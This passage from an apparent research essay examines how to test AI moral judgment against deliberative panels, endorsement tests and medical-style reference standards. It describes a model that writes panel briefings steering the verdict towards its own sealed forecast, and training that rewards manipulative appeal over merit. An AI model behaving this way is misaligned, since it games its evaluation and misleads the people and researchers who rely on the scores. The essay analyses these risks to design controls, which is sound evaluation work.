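Four cases are far too few, since one surprising verdict could reverse the ranking. The Dallas panel got through 47 proposals in a weekend, so a few dozen cases are feasible. Researchers should also ask people outside the panels to predict the final averages, so that the model's forecasts can be compared with human forecasts. People may not be very good at making these predictions. Niella and Hodges (2020), in *Polarized Moral and Political Discussions*, found that people who only imagined discussing an issue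 underestimated how often pairs who actually discussed it would agree on how wrong it was. A model could beat human forecasters just by predicting more agreement than they do.

### Does discussion make people more extreme?

Groups often end up with a more extreme version of the view they started with. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this the law of group polarisation. He argues, according to Fishkin and colleagues, that a group that leans one way will hear more arguments for that side, and that its members will shift to keep up with one another. If he is right, deliberation could move a panel's verdict further from considered moral judgment, and a model that predicted the final verdict well would be predicting that distortion.

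Fishkin's team replies that balanced briefings and moderators supply the missing arguments, while private questionnaires reduce the pressure to keep up with the group. Evidence on moral cases suggests that polarisation is common but not inevitable. Even with two minutes and no moderator, the groups in Buenos Aires became more extreme in 41.1% of discussions and less extreme in 42.5%, and the shifts towards the middle were larger on average.

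The Dallas results answer the objection less completely than they seem to. The gap between the parties on refugees shrank because both moved in the same direction and Republicans moved further. Weighted by the number of Democrats and Republicans present, their combined average fell from about 4.8 to about 3.3. Together they had leaned very slightly against admitting fewer refugees and ended up clearly against it, as Sunstein's law would predict. We would also expect this shift if most people had learned something that favoured refugees.

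Researchers can distinguish the two explanations by comparing the small groups. Random assignment gives some groups an initial majority for a proposal and others a majority against it. If each group moves further towards its initial majority's side, the members are influencing one another in the way Sunstein describes. If groups that started on opposite sides all move in one direction, the briefing or the arguments are a better explanation. Researchers could also have a model predict each group's movement, to see whether it had learned how the arguments affect people or how group members influence one another.

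### Dominant speakers

A few confident people can sway a group without having better reasons. Random assignment spreads them over many groups, so most of their influence cancels out if they are as likely to favour one side as the other. It won't cancel out if they share an outlook. If lawyers talk most and tend to rate broken promises harshly, groups in both panels will drift towards the lawyers' view, and the panels will agree closely even if the lawyers' reasons are no better than anyone else's.

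Moderators can keep talkative members from dominating by asking quieter ones to speak first. Researchers can record who speaks and test whether groups with talkative lawyers end up harsher. They could also run some groups in writing, with equal space for each member. If the written and spoken groups reach the same average verdict, domination probably didn't matter much.

### Panels from other places

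Two panels of Americans may agree because Americans share a mistake. Repeating the test with the same cases in Korea, Argentina and Britain would expose some of these mistakes, but not those that all four countries share.

The most encouraging result would be for national averages to start far apart and converge as people learned the same facts and heard one another's arguments, but they might stay apart. *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* treats this as an empirical question and distinguishes two possibilities. There may be one series of arguments that everyone would accept and that would lead them all to the same view. Or there may be several acceptable series that lead to different views, so that where people end up depends on where they start or what they hear first. In the second case there would be no single verdict to predict, and a model could at most predict each panel's verdict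 separately.

### Who gets a seat

The 526 participants in Dallas discussed how many refugees to admit and whether undocumented immigrants should have to leave the country. All of them were registered voters, so refugees without a vote could not take part. Limiting the panel to voters may be reasonable if the aim is to learn what the electorate would think, but it is much harder to defend as a way to learn whether deporting someone is wrong, because it leaves out the people with the most to lose.

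Random sampling doesn't avoid this choice, since someone first has to decide which population to sample. Including everyone affected doesn't avoid it either, because babies and future generations can't attend, and people disagree about whether the interests of animals or embryos count. The organisers therefore partly answer some moral questions before the panel meets.

One reply is to use several panels, each with a different but defensible rule of membership. Researchers could run one of citizens, one of citizens and recent immigrants in equal numbers, and one of people from countries with no stake in the policy. If all three condemn an act, the choice of members hardly matters for that case. If only one does, a model's agreement with it should count only as agreement with that panel. This method accounts for disagreement among the panels researchers think to run, but it gives no say to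 those who can't sit on any of them.

### When the model helps to run the panel

Organisers will be tempted to save money by having a model write the briefing, summarise the discussion or moderate. If they then score the same model against the panel's verdict, the test becomes circular. Suppose the model predicted a rating of 54 for reading the diary, and its briefing describes the mother's wish for privacy at length but barely mentions that the daughter hoped to learn why her parents had separated. If the briefing raises the panel's average to 53, when it would otherwise have been 48, the model's error falls from 6 points to 1 even though its forecast is no better.

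This can happen without any intention to cheat. A model that gives little weight to the daughter's reasons will tend to leave them out of both its forecast and its briefing. A second panel that reads the same briefing will overlook the same reasons and seem to confirm the result. A company could also do this on purpose by training a model to write briefings that make the model's predictions come true, even if every sentence in them is accurate.

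The Habermas Machine's developers checked for something similar. They tested whether statements that leaned towards one side moved people to that side, and found no significant relationship. Their estimate was 0.11 with a standard error of about 0.07, so a modest effect is still possible. They measured only how far the statements leaned towards agreeing or disagreeing, so they couldn't detect a consideration that the machine had left out. In Dallas, over 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence them, but they could only report influence they noticed.

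The simplest safeguard is to score a model only against panels it did not help run. Members can still ask a chatbot about the cases in the evening, so researchers should ask them whether they did, and check whether those who did moved closer to the sealed prediction than the other members. Researchers could also collect phones, at least during the sessions.

Parallel panels can measure the influence directly. Researchers randomly assign people to panels that read different briefings:

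| Who wrote the briefing | Panel's final rating | Distance from the model's sealed prediction of 54 |
|---|---|---|
| People on opposing sides | 48 | 6 |
| The model being tested | 53 | 1 |
| A different company's model | 52 | 2 |

The difference between 48 and 53 is the effect of replacing the human briefing with the tested model's. As the third row shows, another company's model isn't a safe substitute, because models tend to make the same mistakes. With panels of 169, a five-point gap on one case could be luck, so the researchers would need to find the same pattern across many cases.

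If the panels agree despite their different briefings, the choice of author made little difference. But they may agree because every author left out the same thing. To check for this, researchers can show the briefings to people with unpopular views on the question before the panels meet, ask what is missing, and give one more panel a version that includes it.

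## Asking people to reconsider after they see the model's verdict

If researchers score a model by its agreement with a panel, a model that judges better than the panel loses points where it disagrees. In a test of reflective endorsement, the model can get credit for those judgments, because people see its verdict, usually with its reasons, before they make their final judgment.

The argument for this test is that people can recognise a better judgment that they couldn't have reached on their own. Few of us would have discovered Euclid's proof that there is no largest prime number, but most people can follow it. If you multiply together all the primes on any finite list and add 1, the result has a prime factor that isn't on the list. Something similar can happen with moral questions. Suppose a man with dementia asks a nurse when his dead wife is coming, and the nurse answers "later". Everyone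 on a panel calls this a harmless kindness, but a model calls it wrong because the man will spend the afternoon waiting at the window. Several members may see at once that they had overlooked this.

However, moral arguments are harder to check than proofs. A reader can check a proof line by line, and a false proof tends to lose supporters as more people examine it. The argument about the nurse depends on the premise that an afternoon of false hope is worse than hearing again that one's wife is dead. Some people will reject that premise, and no calculation will show that they are wrong. People may also reject a better verdict, as the residents of the prejudiced town might reject the rating they would give under idealising conditions.

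### A second look at 5,284 ratings

In *MM-SCALE*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of moral ratings. They generated 8,444 pictures by computer and paired each with several written actions, such as accepting an opened bottle of water from an older stranger on a hot day. Three annotators from the United States or Britain rated how acceptable each action was, from 1 to 5. A vision-language model, which takes pictures as well as text, also rated the actions. If its rating differed from an annotator's by at least one point, the software asked the annotator to confirm or change their rating.

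Annotators were asked to reconsider their ratings of 5,284 of the 21,977 actions, and they changed 366 of those ratings, or 6.9%. They were probably right to keep most of them. Park and colleagues later tested six models on pairs of actions that shared a picture and that people had rated at least a point apart. The models ordered the two actions as people did only 53–62% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A single annotator agreed with the other two 72% of the time. If the model that triggered the requests to reconsider was no better than these six, many of the disagreements were its own mistakes.

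The 6.9% counts every changed rating, including those that moved away from the model's, such as a change from 2 to 1 when the model gave a 4. It therefore doesn't measure how often annotators endorsed the model's rating. The software also didn't prompt annotators to confirm ratings that were close to the model's, so we can't tell how many ratings they would have changed anyway.

Park and colleagues checked whether the second looks had affected their results. Leaving out the rechecked actions changed a standard ranking score by less than 0.01. But all six models scored between 0.93 and 0.95 on that measure, so it barely distinguished good models from bad ones and might not have shown a real effect. Park and colleagues used the second look to check the annotations, though, and never claimed that it measured the model's moral judgment.

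### Rechecking only the disagreements

Suppose a company's model and a group of people agree on 820 of 1,000 cases. The company asks the people to reconsider the other 180 after seeing the model's verdict, and they switch to its verdict on 30% of them, regardless of its merit. That is 54 cases, so agreement rises from 82% to 87.4%.

The model is no better than it was, and neither are the people. Suppose that each case has one right answer out of two, and that the model was right in half of the 180 disputed cases:

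| | Before rechecking | After rechecking |
|---|---|---|
| Cases on which people and the model agree | 820 | 874 |
| Disputed cases that the model has right | 90 | 90 |
| Disputed cases that people have right | 90 | 90 |

People corrected 27 of their mistakes and made 27 new ones.

Medical researchers call this practice discrepant analysis and have used it when a new test disagrees with an older, imperfect one. In *Value of composite reference standards in diagnostic research*, Naaktgeboren, Bertens and colleagues warn that it can only increase agreement. The FDA, the American agency that regulates medical tests, explains in its guidance to manufacturers that researchers recheck only the disputed results, so they can remove disagreements but can't find new ones. Even settling the disputed cases by tossing a coin would improve the agreement score.

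The FDA's example shows that even a perfect arbiter doesn't solve the problem. A new test and an old one agree on 211 of 220 patients, or 95.9%. Researchers retest the other nine patients with a method that is always right, and correct the old test's result wherever it was wrong. Apparent agreement rises to 219 patients, or 99.5%. But the new test was right about only 212 patients, because both tests were wrong about seven of the 211 they had agreed on.

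In a moral test, people and the model may share a bias in the cases that nobody rechecks. If a model has learned to exaggerate the risk of abduction as Anna, Ben and Carla do, its verdict on the parent who leaves a ten-year-old at home will match theirs, and nobody will be asked to reconsider the case.

Rechecking only the cases where people disagree with the model would raise measured agreement even if people never saw the model's verdicts, because some people change their answers whenever researchers ask again. Suppose people and the model agree on 820 of 1,000 cases, and 40 of the 180 disputes disappear when people answer again. If their second answers are as noisy as their first, about 40 new disputes should arise among the other 820 cases, so overall agreement should stay at about 82%. A researcher who rechecked only the 180 disputed cases would miss the new disputes and report agreement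 of 86%.

The FDA therefore recommends reporting the original results and rechecking at least some of the agreements as well. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review of ways to assess tests when no perfect standard exists, notes that experts usually advise against discrepant analysis because it gives biased estimates.

### Advice on both sides

A model can also change people's minds without being right, as Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) showed in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*. In December 2022, they repeatedly asked the first public version of ChatGPT whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some of its answers were for the sacrifice and others against it. They kept three of each and showed one to each participant, who then judged one of two dilemmas. In the first, a person can switch a runaway trolley onto a track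 where it will kill one person instead of five. In the second, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger off a bridge in front of it.

The advice shifted people's judgments in both dilemmas and reversed the majority in the bridge dilemma. It made little difference whether participants knew the advice came from a chatbot or read that it came from "a moral advisor".

Later models are more consistent, but the finding about people doesn't depend on ChatGPT's early faults. Two opposite verdicts on the same case each gained supporters, though at most one of them could be better.

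Asking people whether the advice influenced them didn't help much. When Krügel and colleagues asked participants whether they would have judged the same way without it, 80% said yes. But the judgments they said they would have made still differed according to the advice they had read. Only 67% thought other people would have judged the same way without the advice.

The size of the effect is less certain. Krügel and colleagues analysed only 767 of their 1,851 participants, those who could later say who had advised them and what the advice was. They had announced this rule in advance, but people who took the advice seriously may have remembered it better, so the effect across all participants may have been smaller.

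Newer experiments support this. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), participants who interacted with a model programmed to favour deontology, the view that some duties hold whatever the consequences, ended up 0.77 standard deviations more deontological than a control group. That puts the typical participant who used this model above about 78% of the control group. Participants who interacted with a utilitarian model ended up 0.67 standard deviations more utilitarian than the control group. A researcher who had tested only one of these models could have reported that people came to see the merits of its theory.

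*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) adapted Solomon Asch's 1950s experiment, in which people judged the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same wrong answer. The study gave 165 people moral dilemmas along with answers that contradicted generally accepted moral norms. These answers came from a majority of other people, an AI model that answered briefly, or an AI model that also explained its choices. The model that explained its choices influenced people about as much as the human majority did. So giving reasons along with a verdict, as the endorsement test usually does, may win support even for verdicts that most people would call wrong.

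The 30% in the worked example is also plausible. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), younger and older adults judged the two trolley dilemmas and then read a model's arguments against their judgment. About 32% reversed their verdict on the switch dilemma and 37% on the footbridge dilemma. Some of them might have changed their minds without reading anything, and the study didn't test whether counterarguments from a person would have worked as well. The model was also meant to oppose every participant, and a model that does this will change many people's minds without favoring either verdict.

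### Defending a verdict one never gave

A researcher might try to screen out thoughtless endorsements by asking people to explain why they now accept the model's verdict. *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, by Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012), suggests that many such endorsements would still get through. They asked 160 people in Sweden to rate how much they agreed with twelve moral statements on a paper survey. One was that the government ought to forbid large-scale surveillance of email as a means of fighting crime.

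The survey was designed to trick participants. When they turned the page, a patch of glue on the back of the clipboard peeled off two of the statements and exposed their opposites underneath. Someone who had agreed that the government should forbid surveillance now seemed to have agreed that it should permit it. The researchers then asked participants to read out some of their answers and explain them.

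Participants missed most of the reversals, and 69% of them missed at least one of the two. Many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. Psychologists call this failure "choice blindness".

Some of these people may have had no firm view, or may have misread the statement the second time. Either way, they could give good reasons for a position they had never chosen. A person who accepts a model's verdict and defends it well may likewise have thought of the reasons only after accepting it.

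### Better than champion debaters

Models are now also very good at arguing for whatever position someone gives them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had people rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chat by text with a person or an AI arguing for it, and rate it again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a chat about something unrelated, and how much further AI moved it:

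| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (points) | AI's advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had picked the proposals they expected to argue for most persuasively, prepared for about eight hours and competed for cash prizes. Before the coached round, they could study the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Among people who had opposed a proposal at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a charity.

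Much of the AI's advantage seems to have come from the amount it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

The AI chose its facts to support one side, as Marshall did when he listed facts about the death penalty. It would presumably have found plenty of facts against the same proposals if it had been instructed to argue against them. This weakens the case for welcoming the result on the grounds that information is an idealising condition and people who hear more facts are better informed. The experiments were mostly about policy, and moral convictions may be harder to shift, although the advice experiments suggest that they shift too.

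### Distrust of machines

People may also reject a verdict because it comes from a machine. Across four studies with 2,604 participants, *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) found that people trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones. Even participants who agreed with an AI's decision expected to disagree with it more often in future than they would with a human adviser.

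Myers and Everett mainly asked what people thought of the adviser. Krügel and colleagues' trolley experiment measured whether people's judgments followed the advice, and found that naming ChatGPT as the source barely weakened its influence. These results seem to conflict, but people can distrust a machine and still follow its advice, so their stated distrust is poor evidence that they resist its influence.

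In *The Moral Turing Test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024) showed 230 people moral judgments without saying whether other people or GPT-3.5, an older model, had written them. Participants guessed the source of each judgment and said whether they agreed with it. For dilemmas in which the person would do the harm directly, such as pushing someone off a bridge, participants preferred the model's justifications. Yet they agreed less with answers they believed a machine had written, which Garcia and colleagues call an anti-AI bias. Participants may also have guessed that a machine wrote an answer because they disliked it.

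Removing the label doesn't fully hide the source. Participants guessed it better than chance, even after the researchers shortened some of the model's answers and added typing errors. Having one writer put every verdict and argument into the same style would be safer.

### Training a model to win endorsement

These problems get worse if developers train a model to win endorsement. Developers commonly have people rate a model's answers, train a second model to predict the ratings, and reward the original model for answers with high predicted ratings. If the rating records whether people accepted a verdict after thinking about it, training will reward anything that raises acceptance, which may include a longer answer, a compliment, or a premise the reader already believes, as well as a better verdict.

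Suppose the acceptance score of an answer is the sum of its merit and its appeal, which vary independently. Merit has a standard deviation of 1 and appeal has a standard deviation of 2. If both follow a bell curve, the best-scoring of 100 answers will on average beat the mean score by about

2.5 × √(1² + 2²) ≈ 5.6 points.

Merit accounts for 1/(1² + 2²), or one fifth, of the variance in the scores, so we should expect it to contribute about 1.1 of those points and appeal about 4.5. Choosing by merit alone would have gained about 2.5 points of merit. Selecting for endorsement therefore produces better verdicts in this example, but it mostly adds appeal. If merit and appeal conflict, perhaps because the best answers contain doubts that readers dislike, the winning verdict could be worse than average.

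The AI researcher Abram Demski makes a more general argument in *Legitimate Deliberation*. He says that Alice endorses Bob's opinion on a question if she expects to adopt it on learning what it is. In terms of probability,

P_Alice(claim | Bob gives it probability *p*) = *p*.

Alice endorses a forecaster about rain if, on hearing that the forecaster put the chance at 70%, she would put it at 70% too. Demski then imagines an AI that learns to predict what people will endorse and searches for whatever they would endorse most. He thinks such a system is "probably exploiting some illegitimate corner-case in our endorsement heuristics". People judge reasoning by rough signs, such as confidence and detail, which usually work. A powerful search will find the answers that show these signs most strongly, and many of those answers will not be well reasoned.

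Demski would aim for legitimacy instead, meaning the good reasoning that people are trying to endorse. He lists many possible signs of it, including valid logic, credible assumptions, and the lack of an equally good argument for the opposite conclusion. Approval that an AI got by manipulating people wouldn't count. He also suggests a milder use of endorsement called quantilising, in which the AI picks at random from, say, the top tenth of answers. This makes it less likely to choose the answer that best exploits people's weaknesses.

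A commenter on Demski's essay objects that people have conflicting ideas of legitimacy, which could lead them to different conclusions. The word "unbiased" raises the same difficulty. Demski expects legitimacy to be complicated and hopes people and AI systems can improve their understanding of it together.

Developers could avoid part of the problem by training a model on something other than endorsement and using endorsement only for a final test. But they would also have to avoid choosing between versions by how much users like them, since that also selects for appeal. Users and models can also influence each other over time. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* found that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next. It warns that a model that picks up its users' moral leanings may reinforce them by repeating them as advice.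 High endorsement would then partly show that the model and its users had come to share the same leanings.

### Controls for an endorsement test

Researchers can rule out many of these explanations, and have already tried several of the necessary controls in other experiments:

| Control | What it helps to exclude | Who has tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Presenting false verdicts as the model's | Yielding to anything the model says | *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* came close, with answers that broke accepted norms |
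| Arguing equally well for both sides | Winning because nobody argues back | Krügel and colleagues in part, by giving different people opposite advice |
| Hiding the source | Trust or distrust of machines | Krügel and colleagues, Garcia and colleagues |
| Rechecking agreements too | The bias of discrepant analysis | The FDA recommends it for medical tests, but Park and colleagues rechecked only disagreements |
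| Asking again weeks later | Influence that fades | Bohm and Vogel, with students of a death penalty class |
| Asking beforehand which influences people accept | Influence that people themselves reject | Apparently nobody, for a model's moral verdicts |

Suppose that 1,000 people judge the nurse's lie. At first 600 call it acceptable and 400 call it wrong, and the model calls it wrong. Researchers show the model's verdict and argument to half of the people who disagree with it. They give half of the people who agree with it the opposite verdict, with an argument for it, and say that this is the model's view. The others simply think again:

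| First verdict | What people then see | Share who change their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | The model's real verdict, "wrong" | 30% |
| Acceptable | A request to think again | 8% |
| Wrong | A false verdict, "acceptable" | 24% |
| Wrong | A request to think again | 8% |

A company that ran only the first row would report that the model had convinced 30% of the people who disagreed with it. Of those 30 points, 8 would occur if people were only asked to think again, and another 16 would occur even if they were shown the false verdict. Only the remaining 6 depend on which verdict people saw. With 300 people in the first row and 200 in the third, that difference has a standard error of about 4 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The false verdict is the opposite of the model's, so nobody has to know in advance which one is right. But the researchers have to deceive participants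 for a while, and should tell them the truth afterwards.

It makes more sense to match the effort put into the two arguments than to match how persuasive they are. The same writer, human or AI, gets the same time and number of words for each side. If a researcher instead tried out several versions on other people and picked a pair that converted equal numbers, this would remove any advantage a verdict had from having better reasons behind it. When effort is matched, any remaining difference in persuasiveness may come from the reasons available. It may also come from a bias that the readers share, since the residents of the prejudiced town would probably find the argument for turning the family away more convincing.

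The delayed retest measures whether people still accept the verdict once the conversation is no longer fresh in their minds. The trolley experiment lasted about five minutes, so it couldn't test this. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study in which military cadets received moral advice from AI, suggests testing over a longer period whether people adopt an adviser's moral outlook. As with the death penalty classes, a verdict isn't necessarily better because it lasts. Participants who return after a month should also say whether they have talked to the model since.

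The last control lets people set their own standards before the model can influence them. Researchers ask what they would be content to let change their minds. Most people would presumably accept a fact they didn't know or a consideration they had overlooked, and reject flattery or the sheer length of a reply. The researchers then vary those influences at random. If people who said that length shouldn't matter yield to a 300-word argument 30% of the time and to a 50-word argument with the same main points 18% of the time, then 12 of the 30 percentage points come from an influence they had rejected. Participants don't have to judge what changed their minds, which those in the trolley experiment did badly, because the researchers can measure it by comparing how often people yield under each condition.

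Some people will say beforehand that they're happy to follow a model because it is usually right. By their own standards, they can accept its verdict without reading the argument. The researchers should analyse their responses separately, because an endorsement based on the model's reputation is not independent evidence that the model deserves that reputation.

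## How medicine evaluates a test that may be better than its reference standard

Medical researchers often have to evaluate a new test when no perfect test exists. They score it against the accepted reference standard, and every disagreement counts as the new test's mistake. BMJ's *Tarnished gold* (2012) gives the example of PCR, which detects a microbe's genetic material, scored against growing the microbe in a laboratory. A "false positive" may be a real infection whose microbe didn't grow. Similarly, an AI model that judges moral questions better than the human panel it is scored against loses points when it is right and the panel is wrong.

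If the reference standard is right in 90% of cases, a perfect test scored against it would get 90%, and a test that made exactly the same mistakes as the standard would get 100%. McHugh, Snyder and Yager (2019), in *The effect of uncertainty in patient classification on diagnostic performance estimations*, simulated 100 sick and 100 healthy patients. When the standard misclassified a random 5% of them, the share of sick patients that the new test appeared to detect fell from 97.0% to 92.9%, although the test hadn't changed.

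Systematic errors in the standard are harder to notice than random ones, because several doctors can agree and all be wrong. If the new test shares their bias, its score rises. McHugh and colleagues consider such inflation rare and expect it only when the test and the standard both have little noise, since noise makes their errors match less often. A language model scored against the average of many raters may well meet that condition, since the model's answers and the average may both vary little.

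Researchers can also evaluate a test only on cases where the reference standard is most likely to be right. In a trial of a sepsis test, three outside experts and the trial's own doctors all gave the same diagnosis for 290 of 447 patients, and McHugh and colleagues treated those diagnoses as the most trustworthy. Evaluating an AI model's moral judgment only on cases where people agree would leave mostly cases on which people seldom need advice.

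### A fair umpire

*When Should a New Test Become the Current Reference Standard?* (Glasziou, Irwig and Deeks, 2008) suggests replacing the missing standard with a "fair umpire", a third measure that can distinguish sick from healthy patients to some extent and isn't biased in favour of either test. Researchers apply it to the patients on whom the old and new tests disagree. The umpire can be the patients' later outcomes, their response to treatment, their exposure to a cause of the disease, or the result of another test.

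This resembles discrepant analysis, which also rechecks only the disagreements, but researchers draw a different conclusion from the recheck. When two tests agree, both are right or both are wrong, so those cases can't make one more accurate than the other. In the FDA's example, the perfect arbiter found the new test right in eight of the nine disagreements. The new test was therefore right about seven more patients than the old one, though this doesn't show how accurate it is overall.

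The umpire can make many mistakes if they don't favour either side. Suppose a model and a panel disagree about 100 acts, and the model's verdict matches the target response on 60 of them. An umpire who is right 70% of the time, whichever side is right, will on average side with the model on

60 × 0.7 + 40 × 0.3 = 54

of them. The model's lead shrinks from 20 cases to 8 but doesn't turn into a deficit. A poor umpire does require a much larger test, since 54 out of 100 could easily be luck. It would take about 600 disputes to put a result of 54% two standard errors above an even split.

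Bell, Semsarian and Doust (2020) apply the idea to heart disease in *Why We Might Not Need to Stress About Ruling Out Inducible Myocardial Ischemia*. Doctors use stress tests and imaging to find out whether exertion leaves a patient's heart muscle short of blood. A study of 1,896 patients examined whether a blood test for troponin, a sign of damage to the heart muscle, could rule this out more simply. Troponin failed when scored against the experts' reading of the images, because no cutoff reached the required 90% on both of the study's safety measures.

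Bell and colleagues then looked at which patients later died. Death rates differed more between patients with high and low troponin than between patients with and without a positive stress test, so troponin may predict patients' outcomes better. The comparison somewhat favors troponin, because the study divided patients into four groups by troponin level but only two by stress test, and the top and bottom quarters of a group will usually differ more than its two halves. Bell and colleagues also read the differences off graphs for all the patients instead of counting deaths among those for whom the tests disagreed.

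In the same study, operations to restore blood flow to the heart were an unfair umpire, because the doctors who decided on them knew the stress test results. Patients with a positive result were more likely to have an operation, but this doesn't confirm that the test had found something, since the operations were partly a consequence of the test. Similarly, when a panel reads a briefing the model wrote, the briefing influences the panel's verdict.

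When nobody can observe a disease directly, researchers can compare tests by how well they track exposure to its cause. For nearly a century, doctors had only a skin test for latent tuberculosis, in which a person carries the bacteria without being ill. Pai, Dheda and colleagues (2007), in *T-cell assays for the diagnosis of latent tuberculosis infection*, report that in places where the disease is uncommon, newer blood tests track signs of exposure better than the skin test does. Exposure, such as nights spent sleeping beside a coughing relative, is a fair standard because neither test can affect it. Rangaka, Wilkinson and colleagues (2011), in *Predictive value of interferon-γ release assays for incident active tuberculosis*, instead compared the tests by how well they predict who will later fall ill.

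The choice of umpire can change what the tests are supposed to measure. Troponin was poor at detecting a shortage of blood to the heart but may have been good at predicting death. Bell and colleagues also ask whether doctors need to rule out the shortage at all, because in trials a common procedure for opening narrowed arteries had not reduced heart attacks in stable patients already taking the best available drugs.

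### Combining several imperfect standards

Medicine has no agreed procedure for replacing a reference standard. White, Langendam and colleagues (2026), in *When and how to replace a new reference standard for medical tests*, screened 5,396 studies and found only 13 that addressed how to establish a new one. In the sequence of decisions they derive from these studies, researchers define what the standard is for, show that the current one is imperfect, compare the candidates, and ask whether a change would improve patients' care. Five of the six studies that had set a standard for a particular condition used a composite reference standard, which combines several imperfect tests by a fixed rule.

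A common rule counts a patient as sick if any of the tests is positive. Researchers who label moral content in text have used the same rule, marking a text as moral if at least one annotator does. Dendukuri, Schiller and colleagues (2018), in *Concerns about composite reference standards in diagnostic research*, warn that adding tests can make a composite less accurate and that the results depend on how common the disease is. Suppose each judge recognises 70% of wrong acts but also condemns 10% of acceptable ones, independently of the others, and the rule counts an act as wrong if any judge condemns it:

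| Number of judges | Correct verdicts if 10% of acts are wrong | Correct verdicts if 50% of acts are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 80% |
| 3 | 75% | 85% |
| 5 | 63% | 79% |

When few acts are wrong, each additional judge adds mostly false accusations. A good model would then look too lenient, though it might score well on cases with more wrongdoing.

The rule also has to exclude the test under evaluation, because otherwise the test's own result would be part of the standard used to judge it. Likewise, researchers who use a panel of experts as the standard should hide the new test's result from the panel. According to *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research* (2013), only 31% of the studies it reviewed did so.

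### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

Latent class models need no reference standard. They treat the truth about each case as unknown and estimate each judge's accuracy from the pattern of agreement among the judges. In the simplest version, three judges label each act "wrong" or "acceptable". The assumptions are that half of the acts are wrong, that each judge is as likely to misjudge a wrong act as an acceptable one, and that the judges' mistakes are independent of one another.

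Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong. For each judge, let *a* = 2 × accuracy − 1, which is 0 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who is always right. For each pair, let *E* = 2 × agreement − 1. Independence then implies that *E*₁₂ = *a*₁*a*₂, and likewise for the other pairs, so

*a*₁ = √(*E*₁₂ × *E*₁₃ / *E*₂₃).

Suppose judge 1 is a language model, judge 2 is a rater from the group whose labels helped train it, and judge 3 is a person from outside that group. The model and the rater agree on 82% of cases, and the outsider agrees with each of them on 74%. We can calculate each judge's accuracy from these rates without knowing which verdicts were right. The three values of *E* are 0.64, 0.48 and 0.48, which gives *a*₁ = 0.8, or an accuracy of 90% for the model. The same calculation gives 90% for the rater and 80% for the outsider.

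Now suppose the model has picked up some of the rater's mistakes. Each is still right 90% of the time, but they are wrong together in 5% of cases instead of the 1% that chance would produce. Their agreement rises to 90%, and the formula gives different answers:

| | Model | Rater | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| Estimate if errors are independent | 90% | 90% | 80% |
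| Estimate if the model and rater share errors | 95% | 95% | 77% |

The formula counts shared mistakes as evidence of accuracy, so it overestimates the accuracy of two judges who err together and underestimates that of the third. A model trained on human writing and raters' labels is likely to share the raters' mistakes in this way. Using a second language model as the third judge wouldn't help much, since the models that predicted everyday etiquette also tended to make the same errors.

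With three judges there is nothing left over to check the assumption against, because the formula uses three agreements to find three accuracies. A fourth judge helps a little. Suppose a second outsider is also right 80% of the time and makes independent errors. The two outsiders will agree on 68% of cases, whereas the estimates in the last row of the table imply about 64%, so a researcher can tell that somebody's errors are linked. But two explanations fit:

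| Whose errors are linked | Accuracy of model and rater | Accuracy of the two outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| The model's and the rater's | 90% | 80% |
| The two outsiders' | 95% | 77% |

Both explanations predict the same frequency for each pattern of answers among the four judges, so collecting more cases from the same judges would never show which is right. Dendukuri and colleagues prefer latent class models to composite standards, provided the models allow for such links. But it is hard to know which links to allow. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* cites studies in which latent class models with different assumptions about the links gave different accuracy estimates for the same tests, though each model fitted the data well.

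The information has to come from outside the verdicts. A developer knows whose labels trained the model, which is a good reason to prefer the first explanation. Researchers could also mix in factual questions with known answers, such as how often strangers abduct children, and count how often the model and the raters get the same ones wrong. This would reveal shared factual errors, but not a shared failure to care about somebody.

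The researcher also can't tell from the agreement rates alone whether the judges are mostly right or mostly wrong. Accuracies of 10%, 10% and 20% would produce the same rates of 82%, 74% and 74%, so the researcher has to assume that the judges are mostly right. That assumption is reasonable for most moral questions, but it is false for the café in the prejudiced town, where the one fair-minded resident would get the lowest accuracy estimate.

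### Language models among human annotators

Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, used a latent class model to compare how well language models and people recognise moral content. The task was to say whether a text expressed concern with care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity, the five "foundations" of a well-known theory in moral psychology. It did not involve judging whether anybody had acted rightly. The texts were tweets, Reddit comments and news passages that nearly 700 people had already labelled.

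Earlier comparisons had treated either the majority's label or any positive label as the truth. Skorski and Landowska instead estimated how often each annotator catches real moral content and how often they see it where there is none, and used those rates to weigh the labels. The probability that text *i* belongs to category *k* is

P(*zᵢ* = *k*) ∝ *π_k* × ∏*ⱼ* *θⱼ*(*yᵢⱼ* | *k*),

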